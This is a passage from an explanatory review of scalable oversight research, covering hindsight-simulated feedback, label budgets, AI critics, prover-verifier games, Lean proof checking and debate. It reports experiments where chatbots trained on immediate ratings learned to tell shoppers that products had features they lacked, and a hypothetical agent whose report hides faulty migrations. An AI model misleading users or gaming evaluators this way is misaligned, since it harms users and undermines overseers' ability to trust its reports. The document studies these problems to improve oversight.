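The difference was largest for criteria about conflict. The judges with logs reached a verdict on only about a fifth of those, because insults and broken promises were rare in ordinary sessions. The judge in the game reached a verdict every time and agreed with the human labels in 96% of cases.

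Ryu and colleagues counted an undecided verdict as a disagreement with the human label, so the figures reflect both how often a judge decided and how often it was right when it did. A rough calculation from the totals suggests that, on the criteria it decided, the judge that searched the log was about as accurate as the one in the game. More evidence let the judge decide more often, but there is little sign that it reasoned better about each case.

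Letting evaluators choose their own checks has drawbacks. They may choose poorly. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run any test they liked but mostly chose simple ones. A judge that takes part also changes what it is measuring, since a character may behave differently when repeatedly provoked. Some checks would also have real consequences, such as testing an agent's refund process by requesting real refunds. Ryu and colleagues' judge had tools to look up other characters' memories and relationships but not alter them. A company could likewise give a judge read-only access to its live systems and run riskier checks on a copy, but the copy will not reveal faults that occur only in the live system.

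### Judging after the outcome is known

A shopper can ask a chatbot whether a television has 8K resolution, but she can't tell from the conversation whether the answer is true. If she rates the chatbot at the end of the chat, she is rating what she expects to happen when she gets the television home. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared training on such ratings with training on ratings that evaluators give after they learn the outcome.

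In their shopping task, the chatbot advises on three products from one of ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. Each product has a price and eight features. The chatbot can see the full table of features, in which some entries may be marked as unspecified, but the shopper cannot. She has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot questions before deciding whether to buy. Liang and colleagues define her *true utility* as follows:

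- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product that meets it, divided by the price she paid

So if she pays $1,500 for an 8K television when another one costs $1,000, her utility is 0.67.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, served as the evaluator in place of people during training and simulated the consequences of each purchase, while smaller Llama models were trained as the chatbot. When the evaluator rated one chatbot immediately, its satisfaction score rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the shoppers' true utility fell to −0.71. In one case the trained chatbot told a shopper that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the evaluator saw the simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. The chatbot trained this way told the shopper that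 none of the products had 8K resolution.

#### Why simulated outcomes remove the incentive to mislead

Call the shopper's state of mind after the conversation z. It determines what she buys and also what she believes about the products. Let U(s, z) be how well things turn out if the world is in state s and she acts on z. Her immediate rating reflects

V_foresight = Σ b(s | z) U(s, z), summed over all states s

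where b(s | z) is the probability she gives to s. The chatbot's words influence z, and z appears twice in this formula. The chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by leading her to a better purchase or by making her more optimistic about a bad one.

With a simulated outcome, the rating reflects

V_hindsight = Σ P(s | w) U(s, z), summed over all states s

where P is the simulator's estimate and w is the information the simulator has. The developer keeps the conversation out of w. The chatbot's words can still affect what the shopper buys, but they can't affect what the simulator predicts about the product. Making her optimistic no longer helps unless it leads her to a better choice.

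Suppose she needs an 8K television and the shop has none. If the chatbot is honest, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it lies about the cheapest one, she expects a utility of 1, so the lie earns the better immediate rating. Now suppose a simulator that correctly reports the missing feature with probability q determines the outcome. The lie earns

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

With q = 0.8 this is −0.6, so honesty wins even though the simulator is wrong one time in five.

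The chatbot can exploit errors the simulator already makes, even though nothing it writes can change them. Liang and colleagues argue that because the chatbot can't change these errors, it has no incentive to distort the outcome even if the simulator is inaccurate. But if the simulator usually mistakes a certain television for an 8K model, so that q = 0.3, then recommending it to someone who needs 8K earns 0.4, and the chatbot again has an incentive to lie. The method can therefore work with a noisy simulator, but not with one that consistently errs in favour of bad advice.

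#### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Half the people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used the one trained with hindsight. The participants saw a list of products with the features hidden, received a requirement, and could ask about the feature or the price. They chose whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

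| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading people. The differences in true utility (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸) and regret (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵) were statistically significant. First ratings were significantly related to true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the other.

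This evidence is stronger than that in most work on access gaps because real people made the decisions. However, they were shopping to meet a requirement the researchers gave them, and there were only ten scenarios. The chatbots were also versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards.

The effect seems to carry over to other tasks. The two trained chatbots had trained only on shopping, but they were also tested on TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness. For avoiding invented information, the chatbot trained with hindsight averaged 0.50, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the original model 0.44.

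#### How much depends on the simulator

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the small model they were training as the chatbot. The method kept most of its benefit, with a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

But a purchase is easy to simulate, because its outcome depends on whether the product has a feature listed in a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. Their own theorem gives an idea of the problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, then a simulation that stops after N steps can misstate the difference between two policies by up to

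γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this is 3.1 points after 10 steps but only 0.05 after 50. A short simulation may miss most of what matters if the harm comes late. The theorem also assumes that the simulated steps are accurate, so it doesn't cover mistakes that build up over the simulation.

A simulator would be of little use for the database migration. Without the agent's report or the database, it has no information about the missing records. If it reads the report, the agent can influence the simulation. If it reads the database, the company has gone back to checking the environment state. Simulated hindsight works best when the consequences follow from facts that the developer has and the user lacks, such as the features of a product.

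The alternative is to wait for the real outcome. The company could ask its engineer to judge the migration after a month, when some of the 4,000 customers will have found that they can't log in. But this delays the judgment, and customers are harmed in the meantime. Some customers will leave without complaining, and some problems, such as a security hole that nobody has yet exploited, may not show up for years. Even a visible problem can have another cause, such as a website outage that week.

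### Dividing a budget between full and partial views

Judging with full access takes much longer. An engineer might read a report in two minutes but need an hour to check the logs and both databases. Lang and colleagues suggested combining many judgements from a partial view with a few from a full one, which leaves open how many of each to collect.

The closest evidence comes from Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained Llama-3 8B to answer yes-or-no questions about language tasks, first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels. They set a notional price of $0.10 for each weak label and $1 for each correct one, and looked for the best mixture at each budget.

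| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

With a very small budget, it is better to buy only weak labels, because the developer can't afford enough correct ones to teach the model much. Weak labels improve the model quickly at first because they are right more often than not. Once the model has learned most of what it can from them, spending the next dollar on a correct label helps more. With a large budget, the developer can afford enough correct labels that it doesn't need weak ones.

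The shares in the table refer to labels, not money. With a budget of $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so about half the money went to each kind. With $1,025, the weak labels used only about 4% of the budget.

These thresholds also depend on the model. On a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with the minimum of ten training examples, so weak labels added nothing. Mallen and Belrose think this kind of training mostly brings out knowledge a model already has, and a more capable model may need fewer correct labels for this.

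#### Why partial views are a harder case

A small model's labels are wrong because it lacks ability, so the experiment is about a competence gap. Applying it to access gaps is an analogy, and it probably makes labels from evaluators who see only part of the evidence look more useful than they are. The small model's mistakes may be partly random, in which case they tend to cancel out over many examples, but an evaluator who can't see some of the evidence makes the same mistake every time, so those mistakes don't cancel out.

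In the earlier case of 100 migrations, 30 are faulty, and 20 of those have reports that read just like reports on flawless ones. Evaluators who see only the reports will approve all 20. If the company buys ten times as many of these judgements, they will approve 200 out of 200, and the model will learn more thoroughly that such reports are fine. Partial-view labels can teach the model to avoid contradictions that evaluators can see, but only full-view labels contain information about the other faults. A developer should therefore switch to full-view labels earlier than the table indicates.

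The choice of which outputs to examine in full also matters. Mallen and Belrose tried using the correct labels on the examples the model was least sure about after its weak training. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. With an access gap, this method could lead the engineer to examine the wrong migrations. Every evaluator the model learned from approved the 20 undetectable faults, so the model will be confident about them and the method will never select them for a closer look.

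A random sample avoids this problem. Suppose evaluators read 1,000 reports and approve 900, and the company gives its engineer full access to 100 of the approved migrations, chosen at random. If she finds 22 faulty ones, the company can estimate that about 22% of everything it approved is faulty, give or take 8 points. It won't know which of the other 800 are faulty, but it will know that the approvals can't be trusted as training data.

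### Evidence that few people may see

Some evidence is too dangerous to give to everyone who could judge it. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings.

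An academic cryptographer could normally examine a claim like this, so she has no competence gap. But she can't check the proof because she hasn't seen it and hasn't been told which algorithm it concerns.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was in a better position, having learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA had warned the day before of discoveries by AI companies, and the joint statement later confirmed that the US announcement referred to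 the two companies' findings.

This confirmation is valuable because it comes from an organisation with relevant expertise that is not selling an AI model, and because two companies reached their findings separately. But it doesn't narrow the access gap for outsiders. They have to take the NCSC's word instead of the companies', because they can't inspect how it checked the discovery or whether it relied on an American assessment.

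Four papers that Anthropic published in the same week included a theoretical attack on two of the newer encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, outside cryptographers calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. Because the papers are public, anyone who doubts this can redo the calculation. The same article mentions rumours that RSA, a widely used form of encryption, had been broken, but nobody outside the briefed group could settle those by reading a paper.

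A company can sometimes prove that an attack works without explaining it. A cryptography blog post on earlier Anthropic results, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that a full attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The company could even keep the code to itself. An outside expert would create a key pair, send the company only the public key, and check whether the company can return the private one.

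That works only if the attack is practical to carry out. The post also discusses a subtler result, which speeds up an attack on the AES cipher, and notes that such results are harder to verify. A computer-checkable proof would help, but an expert would still have to confirm that the theorem means what the company says it means, and giving her the proof would usually reveal the method. The remaining option is to brief a few independent experts in confidence. Adding experts reduces the chance that they all make the same mistake but raises the chance of a leak. A company faces a milder version of this tradeoff when an agent's logs contain its customers' medical records.

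## Helping evaluators who can see but cannot judge

The salesperson already has the migration logs and both databases, so showing him more evidence would not help. The company can replace him with an engineer, break his task into questions he can answer, or have another model point out the faults. It can also train the agent to produce work he can check, or have a program do the checking. Each remedy supplies part of the skill he lacks, but still depends on someone having the rest.

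### Recruiting and training experts

An expert can supply the missing knowledge, but only if her expertise closely matches the task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review Python code written by ChatGPT. The contractors spent about fifty minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals, but they still caught far fewer planted bugs than AI models did. The researchers blamed short reviews first, then missing knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs. Hiring people who knew the right libraries would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

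Practice can also help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The participants could search the web but had not been selected for skill at checking facts. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice. This was not a controlled test of training, and weaker raters may have dropped out between the rounds. The task also suits practice, because anyone can get better at searching for a date or a name. A few hours of practice would not give raters the expertise to judge answers about surgery.

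A majority vote among the five or so people who rated each sentence raised first-round accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. But a hundred salespeople who don't know what a uniqueness constraint is will still vote to approve the faulty migration.

Experts are expensive, so *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes that a model rate every output and experts rate only a sample. The sample would include more of the kinds of output for which the model's ratings are poor predictors of the experts' ratings. This requires less of the experts' time, but it still treats their ratings as the standard.

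### Splitting a judgement into easier ones

A salesperson would find it hard to judge whether an agent's database migration worked, but he can easily answer how many records are in the old database and how many are in the new one. Comparing the two counts would reveal that 4,000 records are missing, but not that the agent swapped some customers' phone numbers. Splitting up the question lets him answer the smaller questions without knowing how databases work, though someone who does know still has to choose them.

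The smaller questions also have to be very easy. Suppose an evaluator checks a solution one step at a time and wrongly objects to one sound step in twenty. She will then reject about 64% of correct twenty-step solutions, since 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

There is little direct evidence on how well people judge with such help. In the closest experiment, from *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged critiques of a model's answers instead of answering the original questions. On maths questions from China's university entrance exam, a small model answered 46.1% correctly, and people working alone did worse. People were right 53.1% of the time when judging the model's answers and 56.3% of the time when judging its critiques of answers. On an English test with a larger model, people took an average of 22.4 minutes to answer and 15.5 minutes to judge critiques.

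These gains are small. If the maths percentages come from 128 judgements, as the decimals suggest, people were right only nine more times than the model. People who judged critiques also saw more material than people who answered from scratch, so the extra attempts at the problem may have helped as much as the easier question did.

### Critics that point to errors

A *critic* is a model that looks for errors in another model's output and reports them to the evaluator. She doesn't have to find the errors herself, but she does have to recognise which ones are real, and it is often reasonable to assume she can. The salesperson would not have thought of comparing the two totals, but if a critic reports that 4,000 records are missing, he can confirm it in a minute.

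*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Evaluators had the original text and as much time as they wanted, and half the time they also saw eight critiques. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. Evaluators found this flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged about the same share of the evaluators' objections to be valid in both cases (71% and 73%), so the critiques did not simply make evaluators object more freely.

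The evaluators could probably have understood most of these flaws without help, so the critic may have helped mainly by pointing them out. They still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found that models could sometimes detect a flawed answer without producing a critique that explained the flaw, and evaluators can't use information that the critique leaves out.

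McAleese and colleagues moved to code, where the evaluators' lack of knowledge mattered more. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers used these ratings to train a critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF.

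In blind comparisons, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own bugs. Contractors also wrote more thorough reviews when they started from CriticGPT's draft than when they worked alone.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, they showed its critique to a second reviewer, who found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no critique found serious faults in only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Even so, the results suggest that a single reviewer's approval was poor evidence that an answer had no faults.

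#### Invented errors

Critic models also report errors that don't exist. In McAleese and colleagues' study, models reported false bugs and flagged trivial points much more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT fell in between, because they deleted only some of its false claims.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to contain both the real bug and an imaginary one. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 versions of each critique and choosing the one with the highest value of

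reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data, and they did not train a model on judgements made with the critic's help.

The right balance depends partly on the evaluator's skill. Suppose 30 of 100 migrations are faulty, and a critic reports faults in 27 of those 30 and in 14 of the 70 sound ones. A salesperson who believes every report and approves the other migrations is right about 83 of the 100. An engineer who checks the reports and can tell which 14 are false is right about 97.

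Since then, OpenAI has put a critic into everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated code reviewer that was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company by October 2025. They accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to maximise

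P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where each C is a cost. Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. For a programmer who needs 20 minutes to check it, the threshold is 75%. People with less skill therefore need a more accurate critic.

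Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which shows how often they accepted a comment, not how often the comment was right. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run programs caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change. So a critic can have an access gap too. The researchers consider over-reliance a serious risk, because a team may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

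#### Evidence works better than verdicts

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of a model's help are useful. Their assistant split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers compared nine versions of this help with no help. They focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least sure about, where people were more accurate than the assistant.

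Only one version significantly improved accuracy. It showed the search results and quotations but left out the reasoning and the verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

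The full explanation was the most useful when right and among the most harmful when wrong, because people tended to adopt its conclusion, whereas with the quotations they had to draw their own.

With nine comparisons, one modest success (p = 0.023) could be luck. In a follow-up, the researchers accepted the assistant's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had seen the quotations. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the assistant alone. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, because the combination reached 90.3% when the people were more experienced but had no help. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

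Experts may gain little from a model. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) describes a randomised trial at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, which banned language models for some paper reviewers and allowed others limited use. Reviews from the group allowed limited use were 5.5% to 7% longer, but scores and decisions hardly differed. The figures don't show whether either group's decisions were right.

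### Research by people who lack the skill

An early experiment suggested that ordinary people could supervise a model just by questioning it. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who chatted with an unreliable model answered difficult questions more accurately than the model alone or people without its help. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, and from a reading test with a short time limit.

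In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found no sign that questioning the model for longer helped people catch its mistakes on MMLU. People who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for those who were wrong, and people did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The reading test did not, probably because nobody could know the answers in advance.

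Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right with probability m on every question. The pair's accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)m

which beats the model alone by k(1 − m). With k = 40% and m = 75%, the pair scores 85%, although the person has never found a flaw in anything the model said. If the model improves to 98%, the advantage shrinks from 10 points to 0.8. The transcripts can't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. But the strategy would produce the original result without any real supervision.

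The researchers then chose questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the model alone scored 75%, and people who chatted with it scored 69%. People who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, adds that reading both arguments did help on questions the model got wrong.

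#### Twenty minutes on the web

The main experiment had 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from the constructed language Lojban. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second probability. Finally, they researched the question online for about twenty minutes, without using AI, and gave a third.

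Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. Participants were right 73% of the time with this guidance and 74% without it, which is not a significant difference. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have been right 75% of the time. Among the first 67 participants, the group with guidance did significantly worse, but this did not happen among the remaining 39.

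Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, so they were somewhat sensitive to its mistakes. The guidance made people slower to accept correct answers but no more suspicious of incorrect ones.

Many participants said they trusted GPT-4 more because they had found nothing to contradict it. An empty search should reassure someone more if she was likely to find a mistake had there been one. Suppose GPT-4 is wrong 25% of the time, and correct answers never appear to be contradicted. After an empty search, an expert who would find 80% of the mistakes can lower her estimate that the answer is wrong from 25% to about 6%, while a layperson who would find only 10% of them should lower his to about 23%.

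This also explains why a rise in confidence on wrong answers is a bad sign. An unlucky search can make anyone surer of a mistake, but over many wrong answers, a person who weighed her findings correctly would sometimes discover the problem, and these large losses of confidence would outweigh the small gains from the other searches. Her average log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability she gives to GPT-4's answer, would therefore fall, but in the experiment the average rose.

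A person who lacks the skill to interpret sources may therefore become worse at judging an answer when she gets more sources. She will find passages on the right topic that seem to agree with the answer, and she won't notice that an exception in the next paragraph applies. Quotations helped Jain and colleagues' raters, probably because a single sentence such as "the bridge opened in 1932" can settle a factual claim, but one sentence rarely settles whether a court would admit a piece of evidence.

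GPT-4's guidance was also an unreliable guide to where people should look. For the twelve questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that on average only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Even among the suggestions it had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Recchia and colleagues restrict their conclusions to simple kinds of help and questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 is now old, and its mistakes came from only twelve questions. Every participant also saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done by researching first.

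### Solutions that are easier to check

A developer can also train the model to write solutions that the evaluator can follow. Ordinary training may make solutions harder to follow. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two easy tests, its programs became harder to read.

One proposal is a *prover–verifier game*, in which a strong model, the prover, writes solutions and a weaker model, the verifier, tries to tell which are correct. The prover earns a reward when its solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. Anil and colleagues described such games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), and Kirchner and colleagues applied them to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A prover trained this way might write a median function with a separate, clearly labelled line for lists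 of even length. The programmer who tried only odd lengths would then see another case to test.

The method lowers the skill needed to follow a solution. But someone still has to know which training solutions are correct, so developers would train on problems with known answers and hope that the clearer style carries over to other problems. If training didn't require correct solutions, the prover would learn to write whatever convinces the verifier. The verifier also needs to have the same limits in following a solution as the people it represents. A small model may follow a page of dense algebra that a person finds unreadable, and training would then not push the prover to simplify it.

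Trębacz and colleagues see a similar danger in code. A model trained too hard to satisfy an automatic reviewer may learn an overcautious or artificial style that frustrates its users.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a program can check an entire argument on an evaluator's behalf. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians had already proved it in two dimensions, and the new proof covers every dimension. By the next day, the proof also existed in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, a Ukrainian news report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI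 published both versions so that researchers could examine the proof and work out their own explanations.

A Lean proof begins with definitions and a precise statement of the theorem. The author, human or AI, then writes out the argument in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check every step. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and what has already been proved. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry", so anyone relying on the proof should check that it contains no "sorry" and no added axioms.

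A person who knows nothing about waves can run this check and learn that the formal theorem is true. She doesn't need to follow the proof, so its length can't wear her out and a confident style can't mislead her. But she can't tell whether the formal theorem is the local smoothing conjecture. If the statement had covered only two dimensions, the kernel would also have accepted a proof of it. It would even accept a theorem about "waves" that defined them so strictly that nothing qualified, because any claim is true of every member of an empty set.

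Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that, for an earlier OpenAI release, a reader had to compare twelve formal statements with the originals instead of reading 249 pages of argument. But the accompanying file listed the work as reviewed only by AI agents. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model that found the arguments also wrote the Lean versions. If it had misinterpreted a problem, it could have made the same mistake in both, so someone other than the model should check the statements.

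The formal statement can also differ slightly from the published one. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, gives a faster algorithm than the hypothesis allows. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper does, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but a reader who needs the paper's exact figure can't rely on the Lean check.

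#### A correct theorem with a wrong explanation

A successful check shows that a theorem is true, but not that the proof written in ordinary language is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked ChatGPT to translate an argument that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong: at x = 0 this gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct one in its Lean proof, and the proof passed. A student who took this as approval of his own argument would have been misled, although the theorem is true and the checker worked perfectly.

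The same thing can happen in research. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean code. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, whereas the code needs five and proves its bound differently. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that the code can't be used to verify it. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

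The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. A mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper still has to check that step or find it in the code. She may also want to understand why the theorem is true, and she can't learn that from the kernel's approval.

### Tasks that no program can settle

A mechanical check needs an exact definition of success. A theorem has one, and so does a sorting program, whose output must contain the same items as its input in the right order. For the database migration, a program could compare every field of every record, but it could not determine whether the company should have moved to the new system.

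No such definition exists for much of what people ask models to do, such as recommending a legal strategy, choosing a research direction or comforting someone. Other questions are precise but depend on facts outside any formal system. Lean can check that a conclusion about a drug follows from certain assumptions, but only trials on patients can show that the drug works.

A program can often check part of a task. For example, it can confirm that the papers cited in a literature review exist, but not that the review interprets them fairly. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found a similar divide when it compared a model judge with experts. The judge agreed moderately well with the experts about whether a review covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55), but did poorly at assessing how well the evidence supported the claims. It rated reviews by GPT-5.2 far above those by people for overall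 usefulness, while the experts ranked the human reviews first. A developer who trained a model on this judge's ratings would reward writing that sounds AI-generated.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily help either. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers assessed how well AI assistants supported their users' ability to make their own choices. Each worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 with the workers' average. The researchers examined the disagreements by hand and tended to side with o3, though this was their own judgement and no program could check it. They suggest that the workers may have lacked time or knowledge of the subject.

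## Debate tested on both gaps

Most remedies for an access gap do little for a competence gap, and vice versa. *Debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, might help with either. If the judge can't see a document that the models have read, each model can quote the parts that help its case. If she can see everything but can't follow it, each model can point out the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so arguing honestly would be the best way to win.

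Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In most experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

### Judges who can't read the story

In experiments that Parrish and colleagues ran in 2022 with human debaters and judges, one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), also with people in every role. Most of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team, and the questions came from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. Debaters could consult a science-fiction story throughout, but judges never saw it. Because the story was fiction, general knowledge rarely helped the judges, and in 91% of debates their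 initial confidence was within five points of 50:50.

Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotation. The software highlighted these passages, so the judge knew that the story contained those exact words. In one round, the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. The judge chose when to stop, and her score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

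where p is the final probability she gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds she asked for. A round that raised p from 0.80 to 0.83 would just about pay for itself. Without the penalty, the debaters could have gone on quoting until the judge had the whole story, which would have removed the access gap.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though the debates were about a third shorter and revealed only 61% as much of the story. This suggests that it helps to have opponents choose the evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, however, debate did no better than consultancy.

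Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from models. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. A program marked each quotation as verified if its exact words appeared in the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and a 900-word limit.

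| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Whole story | 92.5% | About 89% |

The last human figure comes from the dataset's creators, who tested different people. Khan and colleagues expect their own judges would have done at least as well with access to the story, because the study used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

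### What the quotations contribute

These experiments mainly measure an access gap. The judges could have answered most of the questions if they had read the story, so they lacked the text rather than the ability to understand it. Debate closed about 62% of the performance gap between a model judge with no story and one with the whole story. This is good evidence that debate can pass on hidden information, but little evidence on whether it can help a judge with something she can't understand.

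Most of the benefit may even have come from the quotations. Kenton and colleagues point out that in one of Khan and colleagues' additional tests, judges did better with the quotations alone than with both the quotations and the arguments. Extra rounds of debate didn't help either, which suggests that the debaters gained little from answering each other.

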